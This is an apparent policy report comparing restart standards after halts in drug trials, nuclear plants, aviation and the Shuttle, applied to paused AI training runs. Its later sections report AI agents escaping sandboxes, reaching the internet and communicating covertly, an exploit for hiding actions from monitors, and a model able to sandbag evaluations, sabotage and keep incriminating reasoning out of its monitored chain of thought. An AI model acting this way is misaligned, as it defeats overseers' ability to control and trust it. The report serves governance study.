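Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a developer must pause if its model completes more than 5 of 20 simulated cyberattacks, and the model completes 6. If the same test governed the restart, the developer could resume after a small adjustment that brought the score down to 5, even though the model would be almost as dangerous as before. A test that allowed the model to complete no more than 10 of 100 unfamiliar attacks would be much harder to pass by luck or by training the model for the test.

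A test like this works only if the developer is willing to reduce the capability. A model that stays good at attacking software will keep failing tests of that skill, however well it is secured. Alaga and Schuett therefore also want someone to judge whether the developer understands the capability well enough and has taken adequate precautions. They expect this person to need discretion to assess each case afresh, including social and organisational factors. They do not propose thresholds and say that more research is needed.

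This puts their scheme between the two standards, probably nearer to cause-specific remedy. The review starts from one dangerous capability and need not cover the rest of the developer's work. However, the review goes beyond the failed test, and the scheme also halts other companies' models that have not failed a test. The FAA's review of the 737 MAX was similarly broad, although it covered only one manufacturer.

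The paper describes four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who makes the decision.

| Version | Who decides that work may resume | A weakness the paper identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer | Developers can run evaluations in a way that keeps their models below the danger threshold |
| Pausing agreement | The developers together, under a contract | It may break competition law, and a developer could pay the penalty and carry on |
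| Mutual auditor | One outside auditor that tests every member's models | Developers may not want to give one auditor so much power |
| Required pausing | A regulator, advised by an auditor | Lawmakers are less likely to create it than developers are to sign a contract |

Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor version was particularly promising because it seemed useful to society and realistic. They preferred every other version to voluntary pausing, the version closest to how OpenAI and Anthropic ended their halts in 2026.

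A developer that stops alone falls behind its rivals, which gives it a reason to restart too early. Pausing together removes that reason, but it also makes the rivals wait for a repair they do not control. Alaga and Schuett expect the rivals to want to resume before the developer whose model failed, unless a law or a commitment prevents it. If several auditors used different tests, a company that was behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

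Evaluation carries its own risk. The paper compares some evaluations to gain-of-function research because the tester tries to bring out dangerous behaviour to see whether the model is capable of it. A harder test for restarting could therefore be more dangerous to run than the test that caused the halt.

### A safety case as a restart file

A discretionary decision is easier to check if the developer has to write down its reasoning. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The paper's definition of development includes training, so a developer could write a safety case for restarting a training run.

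A safety case has three parts. The *claim* states what is safe and under what conditions. The *evidence* includes test results and records. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim, and developers sometimes leave it out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises one AI safety case in which no argument connects the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack.

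OpenAI's September incident shows how the parts fit together. A much simplified restart file, built on the assumptions that OpenAI said its safety case for the training had made, might look like this:

| Part | Contents | A question for an independent reviewer to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | This training run will not harm anyone outside the company | Does the claim still hold as training changes the model? |
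| Argument | The model cannot reach the internet, and if it does, monitors will detect it | What happens after the monitors detect it? |
| Evidence | Results of attempts to escape, and records of how quickly the monitors raised alerts | Who made the attempts, and did they try routes unlike the last one? |

The question about the argument turned out to matter most. In September the monitors caught the agent quickly, but the run continued for more than two hours. Detection prevents harm only if someone or something then stops the model. OpenAI's full safety case may have covered this step, but a reviewer could tell that the simplified version lacked it just by reading it.

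A safety case can be used under either restart standard, depending on what the developer claims in it. If the developer claims only that it has closed the route the agent used, the safety case supports a cause-specific remedy. If the developer claims that the whole training run is acceptably safe, the reviewer can ask about anything that might make the run dangerous, which is much closer to full relicensing. A regulator that asked for a safety case without specifying the claim would let the developer choose how broad the review is.

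Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that most AI safety cases so far start too late. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965, and engineers in nuclear power and similar industries start one when they begin developing a system and update it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly used safety cases to argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their design. Test results are only one part of the argument that an engine is safe.

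By this reasoning, a developer should not restart a run merely because it tested the halted model and found no further problems. It would also have to justify its choice of training methods and how it manages the work. After the restart, it would have to keep updating the safety case, which suits training because a resumed run keeps changing the model. Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting the case into parts, such as one for pre-training alone, because decisions at one stage affect the others. These requirements bring the review closer to full relicensing.

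However, they don't want regulators to turn safety cases into fixed rules. Safety cases are meant for systems in which the regulator sets a goal and the operator argues that it has met that goal, as Japanese operators do under performance-based reactor requirements. Reviewers therefore need enough expertise to reject a bad argument, but at Hamaoka even an expert regulator broadly accepted a ground motion figure based on selectively chosen data.

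A safety case can also become what the paper calls "paper safety", a document that merely justifies a decision already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case requires collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This is a good answer in principle, but a company under pressure to restart would still be writing its own safety case.

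Having an independent reviewer challenge the safety case is the obvious protection, but people disagree about what form the challenge should take. Some researchers have suggested reviewing each safety case alongside a *risk case*, which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues note that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the method's designers meant it to replace safety cases. They object to this format, but a reviewer could still repeat the developer's tests or look for missing steps without writing a risk case.

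### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has proposed legislation that would let the US government stop dangerous models. Its first proposals focused on deployment. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have the power to "block or deter the deployment" of models with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe. By October, the company had turned these ideas into a draft bill and was showing it privately to members of Congress, as Politico first reported.

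The government could block a model's release or use only in narrow circumstances, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*:

- The risk must be foreseeable and imminent.
- It must threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- It must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

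The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to order a model's suspension, and the bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. Independent evaluators registered with the department would review developers periodically and report any such imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

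Neither CNA's report nor the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes what a developer would have to show to end a suspension. The developer would presumably go back to the judge and argue that the conditions no longer applied. If so, the bill would work as a cause-specific remedy that is fairly easy to satisfy. A developer could restart by reducing the likely number of victims from 60 to 40, or by showing that the danger was no longer imminent, even if the model was still very dangerous. Alaga and Schuett suggest a higher threshold for restarting, which would prevent this, but the published accounts of the draft don't mention one.

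It is also unclear whether the judge could stop training. The power that CNA and Baker Botts describe covers a model's release and use. The bill mentions development in a provision that restricts other agencies, but that provision gives the government no new power.

A capability trigger might not meet the bill's conditions. When OpenAI halted work on Astra in August, it had concluded only that it could not rule out a critical capability. A judge might accept that serious harm was foreseeable, but would probably want more evidence that it was imminent. Baker Botts points out that the incidents disclosed so far have not caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. This does not settle whether any of them would have qualified, because the test concerns future risk, but it gives some idea of how demanding the test is.

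The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* also describes the bar as high, and notes that the law would regulate the company that drafted it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other frontier developers had gone. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill (H.R. 9925; Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*) that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Senate negotiators were also working on a draft with a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

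### Amodei's November proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November by proposing that the government be able to block training as well as deployment. He calls his plan, published in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an early outline of legislation. It has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. He still describes stopping or pausing AI development altogether as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

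The last principle includes the power to block training. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that this power would apply to models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This wording implies that a developer could get the block lifted by making those improvements. The report gives no separate test for lifting it and does not explain how to measure whether an improvement corresponds to a capability.

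Under the implied test, the model would keep its capability, and training could resume once the safeguards had caught up. This is narrower than a review of everything the developer does, but it could still become broad, because a generally capable model may need better protection against theft, closer monitoring and stronger evidence of good behaviour at the same time. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), in Greek, reports that Amodei also wants risk assessments to cover internal training and government agencies or licensed outsiders to carry out mandatory tests. If the law required these before training and a halted run had to satisfy them again, the result would be close to full relicensing.

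Under the speed limit, by contrast, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build an even more capable one. This would give people time to study the model and improve its safeguards. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

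The developer does not have to prove anything for Amodei's waiting period to end, so the period isn't a restart standard. It is more like the FDA's 30-day review of a new drug trial than a clinical hold, which lasts until the agency lifts it. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026, in Greek) reports that regulators could extend the waiting period, but does not explain what would justify or end an extension.

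A fixed wait also delays more progress as development speeds up. Shortly before the essay appeared, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a 90-day wait would delay roughly as much progress as a 180-day wait would have the year before. This makes the wait more effective at slowing development, but it also puts a company at a greater disadvantage if it waits and its rivals do not.

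Anthropic has begun a shorter trial of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it can't use that model for research on future models, though it can use it for safety work. Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress. Anthropic will therefore judge for itself whether it has done enough, as it did when it ended its summer pauses.

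### Too strict, too weak, or too convenient?

Amodei's plans have met "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). Many of his critics suspect *regulatory capture*, in which regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance.

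Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made that accusation about the November essay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argued that only established companies can afford large legal teams, so they would write the rules and shut out newcomers. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), a column about Amodei's September essay, had already argued that big companies can more easily pay for compliance and shape shared standards than newcomers can.

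The complaint about costs is the weaker half of this argument, because most start-ups would fall well below the limits in Anthropic's June framework. The framework would cover a developer only if it trained very large models and had either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even when they follow the new rules, which makes compliance less useful as legal protection.

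The complaint about influence is harder to answer. Someone would have to define a "corresponding improvement" in safety, and the few companies with the relevant expertise would probably help write it. Each would have a reason to prefer a measure that it already met and its rivals did not. A vague test for lifting a block would make this worse, because the companies could keep arguing in every case about what the test means.

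Le Pogam also worries about the regulator, saying that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. An official with broad discretion could keep a company's training halted for political reasons, or let a favoured company restart early. The October draft offers some protection by requiring a judge's order. A published restart test would also help, since a developer could point to the requirement it had met.

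Others object to government approval itself. The investor David Sacks says Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

Some AI safety experts, by contrast, think the November proposals would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A permanent ban needs no restart standard, but its supporters would still need a test of which models it covered, and developers could dispute that test as they might dispute a restart test.

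### Powers that governments already have

Existing laws give governments some ways to stop an AI model, mostly after its developer has finished training it. Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments that would address the risk, the Commission may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This process settles a concern by addressing its specific cause. The article does not expressly mention halting a training run, and it sets no test for bringing back a withdrawn model.

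California, Illinois and New York have enacted their own AI safeguards. Anthropic's draft federal bill would override state rules on publishing risk information, outside audits and reporting serious incidents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Those rules could give a state early warning of a dangerous training run. Early warning would not itself let the state stop the run, and the list of overridden rules does not show whether another law gives it that power.

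On 12 June 2026, the US government used its export control powers to make Anthropic suspend access to two of its most advanced models. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The News International reports these dates but does not say what Anthropic had to show to get the restrictions lifted, so it is unclear which restart standard the government applied.

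## Speed, thoroughness and gaming across the cases

The table below sets the halts side by side. "None reported" means only that no public account mentions any.

| Case | Trigger | Standard applied | Time halted | Who judged | Faults found outside the trigger | Known or alleged gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT845 trial | One patient's nerve damage | Cause-specific | About 7 months | FDA | None reported | None reported |
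| Lovo-cel, under-18s | One patient's anaemia | Cause-specific | About a year | FDA | None reported | None reported |
| Ohi 3, 2012 | Fukushima accident | Close to cause-specific | At least 8 months | Ministers | None reported | None reported |
| Japan's reactors from 2013 | Fukushima accident | Full relicensing | 2 to 12 years from application | NRA | Possible active fault at Tsuruga 2; low seawall at Tomari | Selected earthquake data at Hamaoka; rewritten rock descriptions at Tsuruga 2 |
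| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, 2021 | Security failings | Cause-specific, including management | 32 months | NRA | None reported | None reported |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | Two crashes | Broad cause-specific | 20 months | FAA | Wiring that broke a rule; a rare computer fault | Alleged coaching of test pilots |
| 737-9, 2024 | Panel blew out | Cause-specific | About 3 weeks | FAA | None reported | None reported |
| Shuttle, 2003 | Loss of Columbia | Listed repairs; recertification deferred | Almost 30 months | NASA | Weak bolt catchers and booster rings | None reported |
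| Shuttle, 2005 | More foam loss | Cause-specific | About 11 months | NASA | None reported | None reported |
| Virus research, 2014 | Laboratory accidents; doubts about the work itself | New policy | 38 months, less for exceptions | NIH, with HHS advice on some projects | Not applicable | None reported |
| Virus research, 2025 | Executive order | New policy, with a ban | No end reported | Funding agencies, with an independent adviser | Not applicable | None reported |
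| OpenAI evaluations, July 2026 | Agents brought down a service | Cause-specific | A few days | OpenAI | None reported | None reported |
| OpenAI's largest RL run, 2026 | Hugging Face incident; Astra's capability | New requirements, perhaps incomplete | Until 28 August; start unpublished | OpenAI | Not published | None reported |
| OpenAI training, September 2026 | Agent reached the internet | Broad cause-specific | 11 days | OpenAI | Similar gaps in other services | None reported |
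| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Agents' unauthorised actions | Apparently cause-specific | Several weeks | Anthropic | Not published | None reported |

Only two rows contain known or alleged gaming, and whistleblowers helped expose it in both. The absence of known gaming in the other rows is weak evidence that there was none, because few outsiders could notice it in a drug trial whose file the FDA keeps confidential, or in a training halt that the developer ended itself.

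### Where the time goes

The time in a halt goes to repairing the activity, reviewing it or writing new rules, and the mix varies widely. In the AT845 hold, the sponsor took far longer to answer than the FDA took to review, and no new rules were needed. Most of the 2014 pause on virus research went to writing rules. At Tokai 2, the safety work has continued for years after the review ended.

Rule-writing is the easiest of these to shorten, because a government can do it before any halt begins. Japan took 28 months after the accident to bring in its new requirements. Every reactor except the two at Ohi would have had to wait for them, even if its owner had finished every sensible repair by 2012. Writing the rules in advance would have removed that wait without narrowing the review.

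Repair and review are harder to separate from the public dates, because operators redesign while reviewers wait, as Tomari 3's owner did.

The table can't show that full relicensing made Japan's halts longer than the FDA's, because reactors and drug trials differ in more than their restart standard. A sponsor can sometimes fix a trial by adding a blood test, while strengthening a reactor can take years of construction. Raising a seawall, for example, would have taken just as long under the FDA's standard.

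Halts within one industry make a fairer comparison. *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope* (Lochbaum, 2006) listed 51 occasions since 1966 when an American reactor stayed shut for a year or more. Lochbaum wrote it for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that wants stricter nuclear regulation. In 15 of these outages, the owner was repairing accident damage or replacing a large worn part. In the other 36, the owner had to correct dozens or hundreds of faults that had built up over time.

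The repairs in his list lasted a median of 1.2 years, and the broad restorations 2.3 years. The real gap is probably wider, since the list leaves out every repair that took less than a year. A restoration was also less demanding than full relicensing, because it usually brought a plant back into line with existing rules instead of new ones.

### What a wider review finds

The same list gives rough evidence that narrow repairs leave other problems unfixed. Another outage of a year or more followed 8 of the 15 repairs, but only 2 of the 36 broad restorations. Many of the restorations came late in the period, which left less time for another long outage to follow. But among outages that ended by 1990, another long outage still followed 8 of 13 repairs and only 2 of 14 restorations.

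All eight of those second outages were broad restorations, so the problems went well beyond one damaged part. Browns Ferry 3 in Alabama ran for just over three months between its two long outages, and its owner then needed almost 11 years to fix the problems. Pilgrim in Massachusetts ran for 15 months between its outages, and its owner then needed just over 3 years. With problems that extensive, most of the faults must already have been present when the reactors restarted after their first outages.

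The comparison is only suggestive, because nobody assigned reactors to one kind of outage at random and Lochbaum himself decided which category each belonged in. The broad restorations also didn't always last. Davis-Besse in Ohio completed one in 1986. In March 2001 the NRC praised the plant's system for finding and correcting problems, but less than a year later workers discovered serious damage to the top of the reactor vessel.

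A wide review is sometimes useful because it forces known problems to be fixed. Before the Salem reactors in New Jersey restarted in the late 1990s, the NRC required their owner to correct 43 technical problems. Congressional auditors found that the agency had known about 38 of them before the shutdown, two for nearly seven years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *No More Fukushimas; No More Fort Calhouns* reports that many of the problems at Fort Calhoun, another American plant, dated from its construction in the late 1960s, and that the NRC had known about some of them and failed to act.

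Reviewers' expectations also seem to affect what they find. In the three years before the Donald C. Cook plant in Michigan shut down in 1997, NRC inspectors recorded fewer than one violation every two weeks. In the first months after the shutdown they recorded nearly one every other day, though most were years old. Lochbaum thinks the inspectors had found little because they believed the plant was good. They may also have inspected more once it was shut.

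Lochbaum describes a remedy from his time as a consultant at Salem. The team leader told the inspectors to assume the systems were broken and to look for the evidence. Lochbaum had 17 years' experience and resented the instruction at first, but he came to think his earlier inspections had been biased towards counting what worked. A reviewer could work this way under either restart standard.

### When is the extra review worth the delay?

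Suppose a regulator has checked the faults named in a halt and is deciding whether to review everything else. A small model shows what the decision depends on:

- *q* is the chance that a serious fault exists that is not on the list.
- *L* is the loss it would cause.
- *d* is the extra chance that a full review catches it, compared with the narrow one.
- *c* is the cost of each month of delay.
- *T* is the number of extra months.

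The full review prevents an expected loss of q × L × d and costs c × T, so it pays when

q × L × d > c × T, or q > (c × T) ÷ (L × d).

With the invented figures L = 1,000, d = 0.6, c = 5 and T = 24, the delay causes a loss of 5 × 24 = 120, and the review would save 1,000 × 0.6 = 600 if the fault were certain to exist. The break-even value of q is 120 ÷ 600 = 0.2, so the full review is worthwhile if the chance of a serious unlisted fault is above one in five.

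If the operator can game the full review and d falls to 0.1, the break-even value becomes 120 ÷ 100 = 1.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the full review is never worth doing, even if the fault is certainly there.

The next table gives the break-even q for other values, keeping L at 1,000 and c at 5.

| Extra months | d = 0.6 | d = 0.3 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
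| 6 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Doubling the review's extra chance of catching the fault helps exactly as much as halving the delay. In practice, speed and thoroughness probably conflict, because a hurried reviewer misses more.

Of the five quantities, the cost of delay is usually the easiest to estimate. Lochbaum put the lost revenue from the 51 outages he studied, which lasted almost 135 reactor-years in total, at nearly $82 billion in 2005 dollars. That comes to about $50 million per reactor per month, although society lost less because other power stations sold the replacement electricity. Nobody has a comparable record for q or d, so both are matters of judgement, and the operator usually knows more about q than the regulator does.

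The value of d also depends on the narrow review. If that review includes a good search for similar faults, as the FAA's did, fewer faults remain for a full review to find.

The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. It treats all the losses as falling on one party, but the operator bears most of the delay while other people may suffer most of the harm from a fault, so the two sides would choose different reviews even if they agreed on every number. It covers only faults that exist at the restart, not later ones like the 737-9's missing bolts. It leaves out the chance that routine supervision would catch a fault before it caused harm, which would make the full review less valuable. It also gives a 1% chance of losing 100,000 the same weight as a certain loss of 1,000, though many people would accept a higher expected loss to avoid the catastrophe.

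If every halt triggers a review of the whole activity, an operator that finds a small problem has more reason to keep quiet about it.

### Gaming a narrow review

An operator that only has to fix the cause of a halt before restarting gains most by keeping the diagnosis narrow. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, shut both its Sequoyah reactors in 1985 after a consultant found that it couldn't show its safety equipment would keep working in accident conditions. The company then tried hard to limit the repairs to that equipment, but the NRC insisted that it also fix management problems already known from its other plants.

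Once the diagnosis is settled, the operator knows what the test will be and can prepare for it. Boeing's alleged prompting of the test pilots is one example, but the best evidence comes from research on performance-based rules, which specify results rather than methods. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* describes how makers of heavy diesel engines passed American emissions tests in the 1990s. They knew which speeds and loads the test used and programmed their engines to run cleanly under those conditions. On the open road, the engines switched to a mode that saved fuel but polluted more.

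The trucks released over a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides. The manufacturers settled for $83 million in 1998, then the largest enforcement settlement the US Environmental Protection Agency had obtained. Although regulators had already seen how the trick worked, Volkswagen later used much the same one for nearly seven years before anyone exposed it. Its cars emitted more than 40 times the permitted level on the road.

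A company can also fit its product to a test without cheating. *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) gives the example of airbags. The official crash test used dummies the size of an average man, so manufacturers made airbags that inflated at speeds suited to that size, which could endanger anyone smaller. Regulators now require dummies of several sizes. A restart test would be harder to rehearse if its conditions also varied, in ways the operator couldn't predict.

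### Gaming a full review

Full relicensing can be gamed too, although the research on diesel engines might seem to favour it because a company can't easily rehearse for a review of everything. Japan's 2013 requirements are also performance-based, and Chubu Electric had to falsify only one important part of its application. A broader review contains more tests, but an operator needs to game only the ones it would otherwise fail. A broad review can also be shallow in places, as it was at Hamaoka.

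Long reviews also create pressure to game them. The Independent reported that Chubu Electric admitted the employees responsible might have chosen their earthquake model to make Hamaoka look safer and speed up the screening.

At San Onofre 1 in California, the regulator gave way to financial pressure without any deception. In August 1982 the NRC ordered the owner to bring the reactor up to current earthquake rules before restarting it, a demand much closer to Japan's standard than to the FDA's. In 1984 the state's utilities commission ruled that the owner could no longer count the reactor in the assets its customers paid for unless it was running by the end of the year. The owner lobbied the NRC, which let the reactor restart that November even though the owner hadn't met the order. The NRC's general counsel had suggested that the courts probably wouldn't uphold the legal route the NRC used.

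Operators may also lobby over the new rules before anyone applies them, though the cases contain less evidence of this than one might expect. Japan's pressurised water reactors got extra time for filtered vents, but no public evidence shows that lobbying was the reason, and the NRA refused to extend the deadline for backup facilities.

None of this research measures whether operators game one standard more often than the other. The diesel cases concern approval of new products, not restarts, and scholars can study only the schemes that somebody uncovered. The research does support the more limited conclusion that a regulator that checks only the agreed test, or only the documents it receives, is easy to mislead under either standard. Coglianese and Nash recommend that regulators work out in advance how companies might respond to a test, and keep looking for signs of evasion after they pass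 it.

### What the restarts that held had in common

A restart succeeds if the problem that caused the halt does not come back. By that test, the 737 MAX's return in 2020 and the end of the fuel ban at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa seem to have succeeded so far. OpenAI's restart in July 2026 failed within days, and the Shuttle's in 2005 failed on the first flight. Four features separate the better restarts from the worse ones. But the cases are few and the features tend to occur together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

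**Someone other than the applicant wrote the list of required actions.** The FDA and the FAA wrote the lists in their cases. At Davis-Besse after 2002, a special NRC panel listed the actions the owner had to take, which covered the plant's management and safety culture as well as its equipment, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The NRC's current manual for such shutdowns makes this routine and offers a workable compromise between the two standards. A panel writes a restart checklist covering the problems that led to the shutdown and how widely they occur at the plant. It may add an unrelated fault found during the shutdown if the fault is serious enough. Any fault rated above green, the lowest of the agency's four levels of significance, qualifies. The panel must also record why it allowed selected issues to wait until after the restart. In the lift example, a dangerous flaw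 in the brakes would go on the list even if it were unrelated to the door sensor, while a minor one could wait.

**Someone independent checked the work.** At Sequoyah, the company wanted to assess its own repairs and refused the NRC's request to bring in an outside firm. The NRC sent its own inspectors instead, and they documented more than 60 problems in one system. Even so, one of the two reactors needed another long restoration in 1993.

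METR and Redwood Research did not verify OpenAI's fixes for the weaknesses they had reported. One weakness was an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards.

The cases differ in whether anyone searched for the same fault elsewhere, and how well. NASA's search in 2005 missed the other foam ramps, and OpenAI's July repair apparently included no such search. The NRC did much better in 1982, when one of its inspectors noticed water leaking from a small crack in a pipe at Nine Mile Point 1 in New York. The agency promptly made other plant owners look for similar cracks, then tightened or relaxed its requirements as the results came in.

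Eleven years later the agency was less consistent. It kept the New York Power Authority's FitzPatrick reactor shut until the company fixed a long list of management problems, but Lochbaum says the agency knowingly let the company's Indian Point 3 reactor run with the same problems until FitzPatrick was back in service.

A search for the same fault will miss different ones. Nine Mile Point 1 had to shut down again in 1987 for a broad restoration that took more than two and a half years.

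**Someone was able and willing to stop the activity again.** The NRA enforced Sendai 1's deadline, but no outside body enforced the Shuttle's. Under its manual, the NRC usually keeps its panel in place for one or two quarters after a restart. Some of the NRC's performance indicators aren't meaningful until the plant has run for a while, so inspectors may have to make extra checks until then.

The NRC also used this power to let a reactor run while the size of a hazard was still unknown. In 1976 a steam generator tube at the Surry plant in Virginia leaked after corroding much faster than expected. Turkey Point 3 in Florida had similar equipment. For nearly four years the NRC let that reactor run for up to six months at a time between tube inspections, adjusting the interval as evidence came in from Turkey Point and other plants. The owner shut the reactor in 1981 to replace the steam generators.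 By then the NRC knew enough about the corrosion to allow longer intervals between inspections of the new ones.

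## Which standard fits a capability trigger

When a capability trigger halts training, the developer usually has no fault to repair. This changes what can count as a remedy and makes any review harder.

### What a capability trigger changes

Because the dangerous skill usually remains after the restart, the remedy has to be safeguards around it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a model that reaches the Critical level, even if the company never plans to release it. The model would fail the original test again, so a reviewer has to check instead whether the model, or a person using it, can get past the safeguards.

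The developer can instead give up the model. OpenAI deactivated the unnamed research model that played a key part in the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Fortune (2026). This removes the capability from only one model. The company still has the methods and data used to build the model, and may well use them in its next training run.

Safeguards that worked for one model may work less well for the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when it released Astra, reports that Astra keeps to security limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol does. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often. But Astra's *monitorability*, meaning how reliably monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, was worse. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and is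 less likely to put incriminating information there. A monitor that was good enough for Sol might therefore miss more of Astra's misbehaviour. OpenAI later held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so clearance of the earlier version evidently did not cover the new one.

Outsiders can see little of this because the developer holds most of the evidence. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on what they are studying, the assessors can see source code, monitoring systems and *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model saved during training. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but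 not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger approves of the four assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

The main obstacle to outside review is access rather than technology. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the readiness of various tools for a halt. It finds no technological hurdle to evaluations by governments or third parties. It gives a middle rating to auditors based inside companies and to defining capability thresholds, both of which would take significant effort.

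Even a reviewer with full access has to allow for the possibility that a model behaves differently in a test. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected too. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to do this, so they are evidence of what Astra can do, not of what it tends to do. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI advises tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further work.

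Test scores can also be too high. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the test material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built another version of the test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently.

A hold on a drug trial protects the participants whatever other companies do, but a careful developer's halt protects the public less if a rival, which may keep training in the meantime, reaches the same capability with weaker safeguards. OpenAI said that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026, in Greek).

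This competition can weaken the standard itself. In 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework saying that if rivals release high-risk systems without comparable safeguards, it "may adjust" its own requirements, as quoted by AiNews.

How far a halt sets a developer back depends on how AI progress works. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models. In one, a developer that pauses for three months ends up three months behind where it would have been. In the other, it catches up once it can train again, for example by using chips and research that became available during the pause. AI Impacts expects the truth to lie in between. Catching up is better for the developer but may be worse for safety, because a sudden jump in capability leaves less time to notice new dangers.

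### Why fix only the cause?

Speed is the most obvious advantage of cause-specific remedy. OpenAI's September halt lasted only 11 days, even with a search for similar faults, and a developer whose rivals keep training is more likely to accept a halt of that length than a longer one. But a short halt is useful only if the repair holds, and OpenAI's July repair failed within days.

The developer also knows what it has to do, because a requirement such as "show that this model can't reach the internet from this system" gives engineers a task and reviewers something to test. The weakness is that somebody has to think of the danger in advance. The Tribune reports that during the September halt, OpenAI's testing agents escaped from their sandboxes through previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and found ways to communicate between systems that should have had no contact. Nobody could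 have named those flaws when the halt began.

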